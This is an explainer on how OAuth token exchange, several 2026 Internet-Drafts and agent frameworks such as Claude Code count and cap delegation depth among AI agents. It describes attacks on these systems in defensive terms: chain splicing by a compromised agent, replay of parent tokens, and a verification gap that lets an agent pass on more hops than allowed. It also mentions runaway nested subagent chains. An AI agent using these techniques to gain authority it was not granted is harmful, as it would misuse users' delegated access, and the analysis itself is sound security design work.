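OAuth token exchange can record every agent that has acted for Alice, but the standard sets no limit on how many there may be. An agent has to request each new token from an authorization server, and the organisation that runs the server can choose whether to have it refuse requests once a chain reaches a certain length.

### One exchange, step by step

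Suppose the orchestrator has asked the search agent to find flights and sent it a token that names Alice as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor. The search agent can't use that token at the airline, because the token's audience is the search agent itself. Under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, it can trade the token for one that the airline will accept:

1. The search agent sends the token it received to the authorization server as the subject token, which represents the party the request is for.
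2. It also sends an actor token, which represents the party that will use the new token. Here that is a token for the search agent's own identity.
3. It names the airline as the service it wants to call, and can list the permissions it wants there.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether the search agent may act for Alice at the airline.
5. If the server approves, it issues a new token, and the search agent presents that token to the airline.

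The actor token is optional. In one of the standard's examples, a client sends only a subject token and receives a new token that names only the user, which is impersonation. Even when a client sends both tokens, the server decides whether the new token names the actor.

The standard leaves most of step 4 open. It doesn't require the new token to carry fewer permissions than the subject token or to expire sooner. In its delegation example, the subject token has 50 seconds left when the server issues a new token that lasts an hour. The subject token normally stays valid after the exchange, and revoking it doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. A company that wants attenuation, linked revocation or a depth limit has to build it into its server's policy.

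### The `act` and `may_act` claims

A field in a token is called a claim. After Alice's request has passed through the orchestrator and the search agent, the airline might receive a token with these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "authorization-server",
  "aud": "airline",
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "scope": "flights",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
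    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the actor before that. Neither has its own expiry date, audience or permissions.

The `may_act` claim identifies a party allowed to become the actor. If the token the orchestrator sent had a `may_act` claim naming the search agent, the authorization server could approve the search agent's exchange and refuse one from any other party. A server could also use the claim to end a chain, by requiring it for every exchange and leaving it out of the last token. That would work like the SPKI flag, except that the claim also names who may act. However, the standard doesn't require servers to include `may_act`, or to refuse an exchange when it is missing.

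### Earlier actors are "informational only"

Section 4.1 of the standard limits access decisions to the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The airline can therefore consider Alice, the permissions, the expiry time and the search agent. It can log the orchestrator's name but can't use it to decide whether to grant access.

Jones and colleagues reason that the current actor already represents the whole delegation history behind it. The earlier entries also call for caution because, as McGuinness points out, a server that issues a new token may copy them from a token that another server issued. The server's signature on the new token shows that it passed those names on, but it may never have authenticated the agents themselves.

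Under this rule, the airline probably can't enforce a depth limit, because counting the earlier actors would mean using them in an access decision. The authorization server has more freedom, because the standard lets it refuse any exchange that doesn't meet its policy. Its position is similar to that of a Kerberos KDC, which records the number of hops in `S4U_DELEGATION_INFO` but isn't required to act on it. Unlike the KDC, though, the authorization server has to count the nested entries to get that number.

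### Why the entries are a poor count

The list of actors can be longer than the real chain. Binula, who was implementing RFC 8693, described on the OAuth mailing list how an actor could exchange a token and then exchange the result again, for example to change its audience or reduce its permissions. The token from the first exchange would have one `act` entry, and the token from the second would have two with the same identifier. Binula asked whether servers should keep or merge such duplicates, since the standard doesn't cover repeated actors.

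A limit based on this list could penalise careful agents. Suppose a server allows three entries, and an agent exchanges its token for a narrower one before each of several calls. The agent could reach the limit without involving anyone else. It could avoid this by using one broad token for every call, but that is less safe.

Binula's two tokens also differ in `client_id`, the claim that identifies the OAuth client. It is client-A in the first and client-B in the second, although the actor is the same. A server would therefore find two parties if it counted clients, but only one if it counted distinct actors.

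The list can also be too short. An exchange that results in impersonation adds no entry. An agent can also skip the exchange and pass on its own token if that is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. For example, the search agent could give its airline token to the booking agent, and the airline would still see the search agent as the current actor. Proof of possession would stop the booking agent from using the token unless the search agent also shared its key or signed requests on the booking agent's behalf.

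McGuinness also describes a case where one client registration covers several agents. If the server identifies actors by their registration, a task that passes through five agents on the same platform may leave only one name in the record.

The number of entries is therefore the number of exchanges that a server recorded. It may be close to the number of hops if the server always records the actor and agents never share tokens, but the standard doesn't guarantee either condition.

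### What should count as a hop?

Binula's second exchange passed no authority to another party, so it was not a hop. Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 try to make servers treat such cases consistently: McGuinness's actor profile and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues.

Prasad and colleagues add an agent to the chain only when it acts towards another party. Receiving a token isn't enough, so the airline would not appear in the list unless it went on to call another service for Alice. The two drafts handle exchanges as follows:

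| What happens | McGuinness | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The search agent exchanges the orchestrator's token to call the airline | New entry | New entry |
| The search agent renews its airline token | The server may leave the list unchanged | No new entry |
| The search agent exchanges its airline token for one that works at a hotel | The server may leave the list unchanged | The server can't treat this as a renewal |
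| Another organisation's server reissues the token for the same actor | The server may leave the list unchanged | No new entry |

The hotel case is closest to Binula's. Under the rules of Prasad and colleagues, an agent that extends a chain must normally exchange a token that was intended for it. The airline token was intended for the airline, so the search agent would have to exchange the orchestrator's token again to get one for the hotel. The airline and hotel tokens would then each list the orchestrator and the search agent only once. However, the orchestrator's token may expire before the second exchange, because the draft recommends lifetimes of one to ten minutes.

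McGuinness lets the server merge the duplicate but doesn't require it to, so two servers that follow the draft could count the same chain differently. Merging also has the drawback that a faulty agent could keep exchanging its own token without ever reaching the limit, whereas on Binula's server the list would grow until it reached the limit. If the search agent and the booking agent kept passing a task back and forth, the actor would change with each exchange, so the list would grow under either draft. McGuinness lets each server decide whether to look for such loops.

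### Chain splicing

Counting the entries also assumes they are true. Chiradeep (2026) warned the OAuth mailing list about "chain splicing", which could put a false delegation into a genuine token.

A compromised agent that works on tasks for several people might present a subject token from Alice's task together with an actor token for an agent that works only for Bob. RFC 8693 requires the authorization server to validate each token, but not to check that they belong to the same task. The server could therefore find both tokens genuine and issue a new one in which Bob's agent acts for Alice.

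The attack succeeds if the server lets any registered agent act for anyone, but fails if the server checks whether Bob's agent may act for Alice. If it succeeds, the airline has no obvious reason to reject the resulting token. The "informational only" rule gives little protection because the false entry is the current actor, which the airline is supposed to consider. The accompanying write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, argues from the text of the standard and reports no test against a real server, so it doesn't show how common the weaker policy is.

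The write-up also addresses the objection that earlier actors are only informational, arguing that companies will use any history they can log, for example in audits, or to check whether a human was involved and how many hops a request has taken.

It suggests a depth limit of three to five levels as one remedy. This would do little against splicing, because the false chain in its main example has two actors, the same number as the genuine chain.

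Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a separate draft for AI agents that act for users, agreed there was a gap. But she saw a problem with listing every permitted agent in `may_act` at the start, because an agent often discovers which others it needs only during the work. She described an extra step in which the agent first requests a token from the server for one particular next agent. The server could check whether the next agent is highly trusted, or notify Alice and ask her to approve it.

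Chiradeep supported this but pointed out that every hop would have to wait for the authorization server, and that an outage there would stop all delegation between agents. A busy agent may also run as many copies with different identifiers, so simply comparing identifiers would reject legitimate requests.

Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied on 12 March that accepting or refusing an exchange is a risk decision for the authorization server. He doubted that one rule could suit everyone. He also rejected the precedent Chiradeep had cited, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, which he attributed to unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer's data a token was for.

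Chiradeep accepted the correction and made a narrower request, that the specification at least name the attacks. As far as Chiradeep knew, no mainstream authorization server checked the integrity of delegation chains, because "nobody told them to look". The request seems reasonable even if Lombardo is right, since developers can't make a risk decision about an attack they have never heard of. The two agreed that a standard for actor chains belongs in a separate document.

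### Letting services use the earlier actors

McGuinness's draft stays close to the original rule. A service should check whether the current actor may act for the subject. It may also consider earlier actors under its own policy, though the draft calls such policies generally less reliable. When a service asks the authorization server about a token instead of reading it directly, the server may leave out earlier actors for privacy. The server must then mark the list as incomplete, and a service that bases decisions on earlier actors must refuse the request.

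Prasad and colleagues define six profiles, and a claim in the token shows which one applies. Under the two "full disclosure" profiles, the recipient sees the complete list and may base its decision on all of it. Tokens without the claim still follow the old rule.

In one example, an on-call engineer starts an urgent fix to a safety-critical system, an incident commander approves it, a security approver signs off, and a deployment service carries it out. The system receiving the change can refuse it unless all three people appear in the list. Under RFC 8693 alone, that system could consider only the deployment service.

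The other four profiles hide some or all of the earlier actors. In a bank's payment pipeline, for instance, the fraud check may need only the identity of its immediate caller, the sanctions check. A recipient can't determine the chain's length from a partial list, so the authorization server has to enforce any limit on the full length.

In three of the six profiles, recipients rely on the authorization server to report the delegation history accurately. In the other three, each agent also signs a statement that covers the task, the chain so far and the next recipient. This should make splicing harder, because an attacker with a copied credential for Bob's agent would also need that agent's signature on a statement about Alice's task. An attacker who controls the agent could still get that signature.

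Companion drafts to McGuinness's profile serve a similar purpose. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds a signed receipt for each hop, and another draft by McGuinness has each actor sign its own part in the chain.

### Both drafts require a maximum

Both drafts require servers to have a maximum chain length, but neither sets a single value for all of them. McGuinness requires each implementation to choose a limit and reject longer chains, and recommends that implementations used for chains across organisations allow a depth of at least 4. Prasad and colleagues require a configurable limit at the authorization server and recommend a default of 10 actors. Recipients may set a lower limit on the part of the chain they can see.

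Both drafts give resource exhaustion as a reason for a limit. McGuinness mentions attacks that overload software with very long lists, and Prasad and colleagues also want recipients to be able to understand the chain. A limit for these purposes can be well above normal use, as with RPKI validators.

McGuinness's figure of 4 leaves less room, and it isn't clear why he chose it. He says it is enough for a chain from a user to an orchestrator, an agent and a tool. But he defines depth as the number of `act` entries, which doesn't include the user because the user is the subject, so that chain has a depth of 3. Either he meant to leave one hop spare or he counted the user. If we count as in Alice's trip, where the orchestrator is at depth 0, the tool is at depth 2.

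McGuinness also forbids servers from dropping earlier actors to make a chain fit. Otherwise, a server could keep every token within its limit by deleting the oldest actor, and delegation could continue indefinitely.

Each server's configuration sets the limit, so Alice can't choose it for a particular task. A chain that crosses several organisations must satisfy all their limits. If her employer allows ten actors and the airline allows four, a chain of five will fail at the airline, perhaps after the agents have done most of the work. McGuinness recommends that organisations document their limits, which would help developers plan, but an agent can't read the number of remaining hops from the token. Other drafts from 2026 put that number in the token.

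Both drafts are at an early stage. McGuinness published the first version of his on 30 April 2026 as an individual proposal, and it expires on 1 November. The June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December.

### Transaction tokens and identity chaining

Two other OAuth specifications cover requests that pass through many services. One defines transaction tokens, which are short-lived tokens for calls between services, such as those inside the airline's own systems. All the tokens for one transaction share an identifier, `txn`. If the booking service calls an inventory service, the airline can later search its logs for that identifier and reconstruct the request's path.

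Another claim, `req_wl`, describes the workload (the running program) that requested the token. McGuinness tells services not to treat it as a substitute for the current actor, and his profile adds the nested `act` list to transaction tokens. A server that issues transaction tokens under the profile must apply its depth limit to them too. The transaction token specification was still an Internet-Draft when he published his profile in April 2026.

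When a request crosses from one organisation to another, identity chaining carries the subject's identity with it. The airline's authorization server can then issue a token for Alice even though her employer's server authenticated her. McGuinness describes identity chaining as complementary to his own draft, which records who is acting for her.

Identity chaining is closer to becoming a standard. The IESG, which approves internet standards, invited final comments by 11 May 2026 on making it a Proposed Standard, the same status as RFC 8693 (*Last Call*, 2026).

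## How do the 2026 proposals for AI agents count and cap hops?

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 put a depth limit in the tokens that AI agents pass to one another, but they count hops differently. A limit of 2 lets the orchestrator's authority travel two more hops in the designs by Li and colleagues and by Niyikiza, but only one in Asor's. Two other drafts leave the limit to a server.

### No agreed standard yet

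All five are individual drafts, meaning that no IETF working group had agreed to take them on when they were submitted. The IETF's website still listed Niyikiza's as an individual draft in October 2026.

Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, reports that the OAuth working group received a new charter in June 2026 that explicitly covers agents acting for users. WIMSE, a related group that works on identity for running programs, held a meeting on AI agents on 3 June and was discussing whether to adopt a general framework for authenticating and authorising them. Asor's September draft still cites that framework under its authors' names, so WIMSE had apparently not adopted it by then. Adoption would not settle how to limit delegation depth, because the framework leaves the mechanics of delegation to OAuth.

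When Niyikiza announced the attenuating-token draft to the OAuth mailing list on 15 June, one question was whether the group considered the problem within its scope. The draft competes with many others, and Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on some part of agent identity or delegation. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The June versions by Liu and colleagues and by Niyikiza expire on 8 and 17 December 2026, respectively.

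Sweeney lists the identity chaining specification as approved for publication, but it doesn't restrict what each hop may do.

### Li and colleagues: a remaining count

In the design by Li and colleagues, an authorization server issues the first token and the agents make the rest themselves. For Alice's trip, it would work like this:

1. The orchestrator asks the authorization server for a token that it can delegate, and proves that it holds a private key. It may also request a maximum depth, from 0 to 65,535.
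2. If Alice approves, the server issues a root token bound to the orchestrator's key. The depth is in a claim called `max_delegation_depth`.
3. The orchestrator writes a token for the search agent's key, signs it and appends it to the root token. The search agent does the same for the booking agent.
4. The booking agent sends the airline the whole chain, with proof that it holds the key named in the last token.
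5. The airline reads the number in the root token and works down the chain, checking that each token's count is lower than the one before. If a token has no count, the airline uses the parent's count minus one.

The root token must contain a numeric depth limit, so an agent can't ask for unlimited delegation as a CA can in X.509. Niyikiza and Asor also require one in the root token.

If the orchestrator requests a particular depth, the server must grant exactly that depth or refuse the request. It can't grant a lower depth, even though that would be safer. Li and colleagues give an example of a server that advertises a maximum of 4. An orchestrator that asked it for 5 would get no token and would have to request a lower depth. This is inconvenient, but a plan that needs five hops is stopped at the start instead of halfway through the task. If the orchestrator doesn't request a depth, the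 server chooses one.

Leaving the count out of later tokens carries a small risk. In this draft, a child token shows which key signed it but not which parent token it came from. Suppose the search agent uses one key for two tasks, with one hop remaining in the first and five in the second. For the first task, it gives the booking agent a token without a count, and the airline would read the missing count as 0. If the booking agent also had the second task's chain, it could attach its token to that chain instead, and the airline would read the missing count as 4.

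The trick works only if the token's permissions also fit within the second chain. Li and colleagues accept that a child token may fit more than one parent, and they recommend a separate key for every token. They also recommend writing an explicit 0 for the last agent in a chain, which would prevent the booking agent from gaining hops this way.

### Niyikiza: a position and a ceiling

Niyikiza's tokens contain two numbers. `del_depth` is the token's position in the chain, starting at 0 for the root, and `del_max_depth` is the absolute ceiling. The server that issues the root token sets the ceiling, and the agent's request has no field for suggesting one. For each child token, the verifier checks that:

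```
child position  =  parent position + 1
child position  ≤  parent ceiling
child position  ≤  child ceiling
child ceiling   ≤  parent ceiling
child position  ≤  verifier's own maximum
```

An agent at the depth limit can't gain a hop by leaving out an earlier token, because each child token contains a hash of its parent, a short value computed from the parent's contents. If the booking agent removed the search agent's token from the chain, the airline would find that the hash in the booking agent's token didn't match the orchestrator's token.

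The verifier also rejects a chain that contains the same token twice, but the same agent may appear twice if it has a new token each time. If the search agent and the booking agent kept passing a task back and forth, this check would not stop them, but the ceiling would.

Niyikiza leaves the verifier's maximum to whoever runs the verifier, and it applies to every chain the verifier receives. This maximum limits both the length of the chain and the ceiling in the root token. If Alice's employer issues root tokens with a ceiling of 8 and the airline's maximum is 5, the airline must refuse even a request that comes directly from the orchestrator, when nobody has delegated anything yet. Li and colleagues similarly require a verifier to reject any count above its configured maximum.

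An issuer that sets a higher hop limit than necessary as a precaution can therefore make its tokens unusable. In X.509, by contrast, a verifier ignores an unnecessarily high path limit. Both drafts recommend that organisations document their limits, but an agent can't learn the airline's maximum from its own token.

### Asor: the same names, counted differently

Asor also uses the names `del_depth` and `del_max_depth`, and intends the draft to converge with Niyikiza's. But Asor defines `del_max_depth` as the maximum length of the chain. If the tokens have positions 0 to *n*, the verifier requires

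*n* < the root token's `del_max_depth`

Asor's number counts tokens, including the root, so a value of 1 allows only the root token and no delegation. Zero is not valid in Asor's proposal, but Niyikiza allows it in a root token, where it has the same effect as Asor's 1.

A verifier that followed either draft in full would not confuse the two kinds of token, because they use different type names for their lists of permissions. A mistake is more likely when a developer copies the depth check from one program to another, or when an administrator takes a recommended value from the wrong draft. Asor has also asked to register the two names, with this meaning, in the shared registry of token claims. If the drafts converge, they will have to use one way of counting.

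Another gap in Asor's verification steps is that they require a valid signature on every token but specify the required signer only for the root token. Both Niyikiza and Li and colleagues require the holder of the parent token to sign the child token.

### What a value of 2 permits

Suppose the orchestrator's root token has a limit of 2 and no later token lowers it. The last row of the table treats the orchestrator as a CA whose certificate has a `pathLenConstraint` of 2, and the agents below it as further certificate holders.

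| Rule | What may follow | Last party allowed | Value that permits nothing further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, `max_delegation_depth` | Two delegations | Booking agent | 0 |
| Niyikiza, `del_max_depth` | Two delegations | Booking agent | 0 |
| Asor, `del_max_depth` | One delegation | Search agent | 1 |
| X.509, `pathLenConstraint` | Three certificates | A payment agent below the booking agent | None |

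X.509 permits one more party than the first two drafts do because its limit doesn't count the last certificate in the chain, which here is the payment agent's.

For the same chain, Asor's draft counts one more hop than the other two drafts. An administrator would have to set the limit to 3 under Asor's draft and 2 under the others for Alice's booking agent to work.

### Lowering the limit partway

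The orchestrator may need to set a tighter limit than the one it received. Suppose Alice's employer allows four further delegations, but the search agent should be the last in the chain.

Under the draft by Li and colleagues, the root token has a count of 4 and the orchestrator writes 0 in the search agent's token. If the search agent signs a token for a booking agent anyway, the airline rejects the chain, because a token with a count of 0 can't have a child token.

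Under Niyikiza's draft, the root ceiling is 4 and the orchestrator writes a ceiling of 1 in the search agent's token. A booking agent's token would be at position 2, above its parent's ceiling, so the airline would reject it. The search agent can't prevent the rejection by writing a higher ceiling in the booking agent's token, because a child's ceiling may not exceed its parent's.

Asor's draft also lets a child token have a lower ceiling, but the lower ceiling has no effect on the length of the chain. The employer would write 5 in the root token to allow four delegations, and the orchestrator would write 2 in the search agent's token. The search agent then signs a token for the booking agent at position 2 and copies the ceiling of 2 into it. The airline makes three checks:

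- The booking agent's token is third in the chain, so its position should be 2, and it is.
- The last position, 2, is less than the root token's ceiling of 5.
- The booking agent's ceiling of 2 is no higher than the search agent's ceiling of 2.

The chain passes, and could continue to position 4. The airline never compares the booking agent's position with the lowered ceiling.

This is probably an oversight, since letting an agent lower a ceiling is pointless if nobody enforces the lower value. BoringSSL had a similar bug in its handling of self-issued certificates. Asor could fix it by requiring a ceiling in every token and comparing the last token's position with that token's own ceiling instead of the root's. Ceilings can't rise along the chain, so the last one is always the tightest. Until then, the orchestrator can restrict what the search agent passes on and for how long, but can't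 use the depth limit to stop it from delegating further.

### Why the authors want a limit

Li et al. and Niyikiza both treat a long chain as a burden on the verifier, which has to check every token's signature and compare its permissions with those of the parent token. Li et al. want verifiers to reject an oversized chain before starting these checks, so that an attacker can't tie up a server by sending very long chains.

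Token size may limit a chain before the depth limit does. Under the draft by Li and colleagues, an agent sends the whole chain in the header of a web request, where many servers accept only about 8 kilobytes. At 500 bytes per token, 16 tokens would fill the header, and the draft's maximum of 65,535 delegations would need about 33 megabytes. Niyikiza expects tokens of 1 to 4 kilobytes and advises sending them in the body of the request instead. The recommended maximum of 256 kilobytes for a whole chain would still limit it to between 64 and 256 tokens.

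These are good reasons for the verifier to have a maximum, but not for the token to carry a number as well. The Routinator developers protected their software from endless chains with a setting in the verifier alone. Li and colleagues themselves say that the number in the root token does not replace the verifier's limits.

Niyikiza's better argument for putting a number in the token is that every hop adds an agent whose decisions the verifier has to trust. The verifier can check that each agent passed on no more authority than it had, but not whether the agent chose well. Suppose an attacker has taken over the search agent, which may spend up to €400 on flights. It gives the booking agent a token for one €399 seat on a flight the attacker is selling, even though the same trip is available for €310. The token is narrower than its parent and the signature is genuine, so the airline has no reason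 to refuse it. A lower depth limit reduces the number of agents that could make such a choice. How much that matters depends on the task, which the issuer of the root token is more likely to know than the airline is.

But the hop limit applies to each chain separately, so it doesn't restrict fan-out, the number of agents to which each agent delegates. Asor leaves any limit on fan-out to the infrastructure that issues the tokens. Such a limit is hard to enforce when agents issue tokens themselves. In the drafts by Li and colleagues and by Niyikiza, the authorization server doesn't need to see any token after the first, so it can't count how many agents each agent delegates to. If each agent delegated to ten others, a limit of two hops would allow 110 agents to receive some of Alice's authority, and any of them could make a bad decision.

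### The cost of a tight limit

The proposals differ on how low the limit should be. Li and colleagues advise agents to choose the smallest depth the work requires, and Asor recommends a low value, such as 5. Niyikiza warns against setting the limit too low, because an agent that can't delegate a narrower token will be under "pressure to reuse broader tokens directly".

Suppose the booking agent has reached the hop limit and needs a separate payment agent to handle the card. If one more hop were allowed, it could give the payment agent a token for a single payment of €310. Otherwise, it has to handle the payment itself or share its private key, which would let the payment agent do everything the booking agent may do. SPKI's designers made a similar argument when they dropped their own numeric limit.

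Some hops also don't involve a new decision-maker, such as when an agent starts a second process with its own key or moves to a new key partway through a task. Niyikiza counts each of these as a delegation, even if the new token has the same permissions and expiry time as the old one, and therefore recommends setting the limit to cover the expected workflow plus a margin for such handovers.

Neither draft lets an agent raise the limit once the task has started. Under the draft by Li and colleagues, an orchestrator that runs out of hops needs a new root token and may have to interrupt Alice to get it. Allowing a spare hop or two seems reasonable where agents narrow the permissions at each step, since the extra agents would have little authority to misuse, but it is harder to justify where agents pass on all their permissions.

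### Telling Alice the number

Li and colleagues want the server's consent screen to show the user the maximum depth before they approve it, along with the permissions, the services they apply to and how long they last. The screen should also explain that the agent can authorise other agents without asking the user or the server again. It should not suggest that the server will see or approve each delegation.

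Permission to use Alice's calendar does not include permission to delegate that access. If the orchestrator asks for a depth of 3 and Alice refuses, the server must reject the request rather than treat her refusal as permission for a smaller depth, even 0. The orchestrator also can't ask for a depth after Alice has approved a request that didn't include one.

This gives Alice more control than a limit hidden in a server's settings, but she may not learn much from the number. She might reasonably take "maximum depth: 2" to mean that two more agents could be involved, when it could be 110 or more. The draft doesn't define how a server should present the number, and it reports no tests with users. A sentence such as "This agent can share your access with any number of others, and they can share it once more" would be more accurate, though it might alarm her.

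Liu and colleagues suggest asking Alice about particular agents instead. Their authorization server can pause a delegation and send her to a page showing which agent would receive the authority and what it would be allowed to do. They recommend this when the agent is new to her, the action is risky (such as a payment), or the delegation crosses into another organisation. Alice would find it easier to judge a named booking agent than a number, but she might have to answer several times during one task. The server can skip the question if she has already approved that kind of delegation.

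### Parent tokens remain valid

A contributor to the OAuth mailing list who signed as Neil questioned a different part of Niyikiza's design. A parent token remains valid after an agent derives a new token from it. The next agent receives the whole chain, including the parent tokens, because the verifier needs all of it. Neil asked what would prevent the last agent in the chain from replaying the root token to the orchestrator.

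Neil suggested considering macaroons, an older kind of token. Adding a restriction to a macaroon removes the value needed to undo that restriction, so the recipient never gets the broader version.

Proof of possession answers much of this objection. Each of Niyikiza's tokens contains its holder's public key, and a verifier must refuse a request unless the sender signs it with the private key for the last token in the chain. If the booking agent cut the chain back to the root token, it would need the orchestrator's private key to use that token. This protection depends on the recipient making the full check, so an orchestrator that accepted any genuine root token without requiring a signature could still be deceived by the replay.

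Asor discusses the same problem and adds short lifetimes and a list of revoked tokens as protection. Asor also explains why macaroons would not suit these chains. Checking a macaroon requires the same secret that created it, so the airline would hold a key with which it could create tokens in the name of Alice's employer.

None of these protections takes authority away from an agent that has delegated it. After giving a token to the booking agent, the search agent can still use its own token, and can sign more tokens until its own expires. If its remaining count is 1, it can delegate separately to a hundred agents and its count will still be 1.

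### Leaving the limit to a server

In the draft by Liu and colleagues, agents request every token from an authorization server through token exchange and can't make tokens themselves. The server adds a record of each delegation to a claim called `delegation_chain`. Each record identifies who delegated to whom and when, and can include the permissions. The server signs every record, and the delegating agent can sign it too.

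The depth limit is a setting on the server, with a recommended default of 5 hops. If a request would exceed it, the server refuses to issue the token. The airline can also set its own limit and should reject a token whose chain is longer, which it probably couldn't do under the existing token exchange standard.

Liu and colleagues give token size as one reason for the limit. Each record takes 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five hops would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes to a token. A server could store the chain and put only a link to it in the token, but the airline would then have to fetch the chain.

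Sweeney's proposal depends even more on a server. The Delegation Server stores Alice's passwords and tokens for other services and never gives them to an agent. To book a seat, an agent sends the request to the server, which checks the agent's permissions, calls the airline and returns the answer. The server must also approve every delegation, and each new grant has to be strictly narrower than the one before.

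Sweeney recommends a maximum depth of 5 because unlimited delegation "creates exponential revocation cascades and audit complexity". When Alice cancels a delegation, the server must revoke its token within one second and everything derived from that token within five seconds. The number of tokens to revoke grows exponentially with depth only if agents delegate to more than one other agent. Five hops would leave 5 tokens to revoke if each agent had one delegate, but 111,110 if each had ten. Sweeney's server handles every delegation, so it could also limit the number of delegates, but the draft recommends only a depth limit.

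Revocation is much faster with Sweeney's server than in the offline designs. Under Asor's draft, the airline may accept a revoked token until it next downloads the revocation list. But in Sweeney's design, agents can't delegate or make requests while the server is down. Asor considers the two approaches complementary and suggests that organisations needing immediate revocation could issue Asor's tokens through Sweeney's server.

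Asor, Liu and colleagues, and Sweeney all set the limit at 5, but they may not mean the same depth. If the orchestrator is at depth 0, Asor's limit allows agents down to depth 4. Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Alice's original grant to the orchestrator has its own record, so their limit could mean depth 4 or depth 5. Sweeney doesn't specify where the count starts. None of them explains why the limit should be 5 instead of 3 or 10, or offers evidence about how many hops agents' tasks usually need.

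## Do agent frameworks already limit how deeply agents can nest?

Some agent frameworks limit nesting depth, but their developers disagree on what the limit should be. An agent framework is software that starts agents, gives them tools and passes results between them. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), Codex (OpenAI's) and OpenClaw (an open-source assistant) all had a depth limit at some point in 2026. Like the limits in the 2026 drafts, the default limits have no published evidence behind them. Anthropic changed its default three times in about six weeks.

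### What each limit counts

In Claude Code, the model can hand a task from its main conversation with the user to a subagent, which works separately and returns a summary. This keeps search results and log files from filling up the main conversation. A subagent can start other subagents if its task splits further. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a verifier for each problem it finds.

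The Codex figures in this table are from May 2026, and OpenAI has since changed its settings. A turn is one response from the model, including any tool calls.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | Can the user change it? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Layers of subagents below the main conversation | 3 | Yes; 1 turns nesting off | The subagent can't start others, so it does the work itself |
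| Claude Code | Subagents running at once in a session | 20 | Yes | Starting another fails until the number drops |
| Claude Code | Turns taken by one subagent | Set for each subagent | Yes | The subagent stops and returns partial work |
| Codex | Layers of agents below the main session | 1 | Yes | The agent can't start others |
| Codex | Agent threads open at once | 6 | Yes | No further thread can open |
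| OpenClaw | Layers of agents below the main session | 5 | Yes, from 1 to 5 | The agent can't start others |
| OpenClaw | Active children of one agent | 5 | Yes, from 1 to 20 | The agent can't have another active child |

OpenAI's *Subagents* puts the main session at depth 0, and Claude Code and OpenClaw seem to use the same numbering. If all of Alice's agents ran in one framework, the orchestrator would be the main session. Codex's default would allow the search agent but not a booking agent below it, so the orchestrator would have to start the booking agent itself. Claude Code's default would allow both, plus a payment agent below the booking agent. The default given in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* would allow two more layers below the payment agent.

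An agent at the depth limit usually has no tool for starting another agent. Claude Code withholds its Agent tool, and OpenClaw withholds its spawning tools. Claude Code makes an exception for forks, which are subagents that start with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork at the limit keeps the Agent tool, but calling it returns an error. Forks probably keep the tool because they are cheaper to run when their tools exactly match their parent's, since the model provider can then reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

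A Claude Code subagent at the depth limit isn't given the tool for starting subagents, so it can tell from the start that it has to do the work alone. If the limit were enforced only when the airline rejected a token, the agent would find out later.

Claude Code also lets a user prevent a particular subagent from delegating, whatever the depth limit, by leaving the Agent tool out of its definition. This yes-or-no control is much like the SPKI flag. A subagent's definition can't restrict which kinds of subagent it may start, however, because Claude Code applies such a list only to the agent running the main conversation.

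### Counting agents across a session

A framework starts its agents itself, so it can count all of them in a session, which a verifier that sees only one chain cannot do. Claude Code's limit of 20 therefore applies to the whole session, however the agents are arranged. One subagent might have 19 others below it, or the main conversation might have started all 20 directly.

OpenClaw's limit of five active children applies to each agent separately. With the default depth of 5, the two limits together allow

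5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

active agents below the main session. OpenClaw has further limits on how many can run at once, so far fewer should be working at any moment. But an administrator who sees two settings of 5 might not guess that the product is in the thousands.

Claude Code can also exceed its limit of 20 subagents running at once, because resuming a finished subagent takes up a place without checking whether one is free. Anthropic doesn't enforce the limit in sessions that use a mode called ultracode. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents in a session, so a long session can use hundreds as long as they don't all run at once.

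### Thirty calls or four agents

A limit on turns is different from a limit on depth, though the two are easy to confuse because both can stop an agent that runs for too long. For example, one agent at depth 1 might make 30 calls to a search tool, one per turn. In another session, a chain of four agents might reach depth 4 with only one call each. The first three agents each start the next one, and the fourth runs a search.

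The chain is deeper than the lone agent's session but does much less work, with 4 calls compared with 30. A limit of 20 turns per agent would stop the lone agent after its twentieth call but would not affect the chain. A depth limit of 3 would prevent the third agent in the chain from starting the fourth, but would not restrict how many calls the lone agent could make.

A turn limit does little to stop a chain from growing, because each new agent gets its own turns. Four agents with 20 turns each have 80 in total, and an agent could use its last turn to start a replacement. When a subagent in Claude Code reaches its limit, the framework marks the result as partial, and the model can resume the subagent.

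Agents can also loop without adding depth or new agents. Since August 2026, separate Claude Code sessions on one machine have been able to message each other, so two sessions could pass a task back and forth indefinitely. A separate limit partly addresses this. A session in the desktop app's Code tab can send 20 messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). The limit was 10 until 9 November.

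### Runaway agents in Claude Code

Before June 2026, Claude Code subagents couldn't start other subagents. In documentation from that time, quoted by claudefa.st, a blog about the software, Anthropic said the ban was there to prevent infinite nesting. On 10 June, Anthropic replaced the ban with a limit of five levels. In a summary of that week's changes, Anthropic (2026) said it kept a limit "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

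Claude Code at first applied the five-level limit to background subagents, which run while the user keeps working, but not to foreground subagents, which the main conversation has to wait for. Anthropic's release notes, reproduced by the site Matins (2026) on 18 June, list a fix for foreground subagents "spawning unbounded nested chains". After the fix, the limit applied to both kinds.

Anthropic's notes don't explain how those chains formed, but some may have formed because agents delegated their entire task to another subagent. Anthropic made agents less likely to do this on 7 July. If every agent delegates its whole task, the chain keeps growing and none of them does the work. A depth limit stops this because the last agent can't delegate and has to do the task itself.

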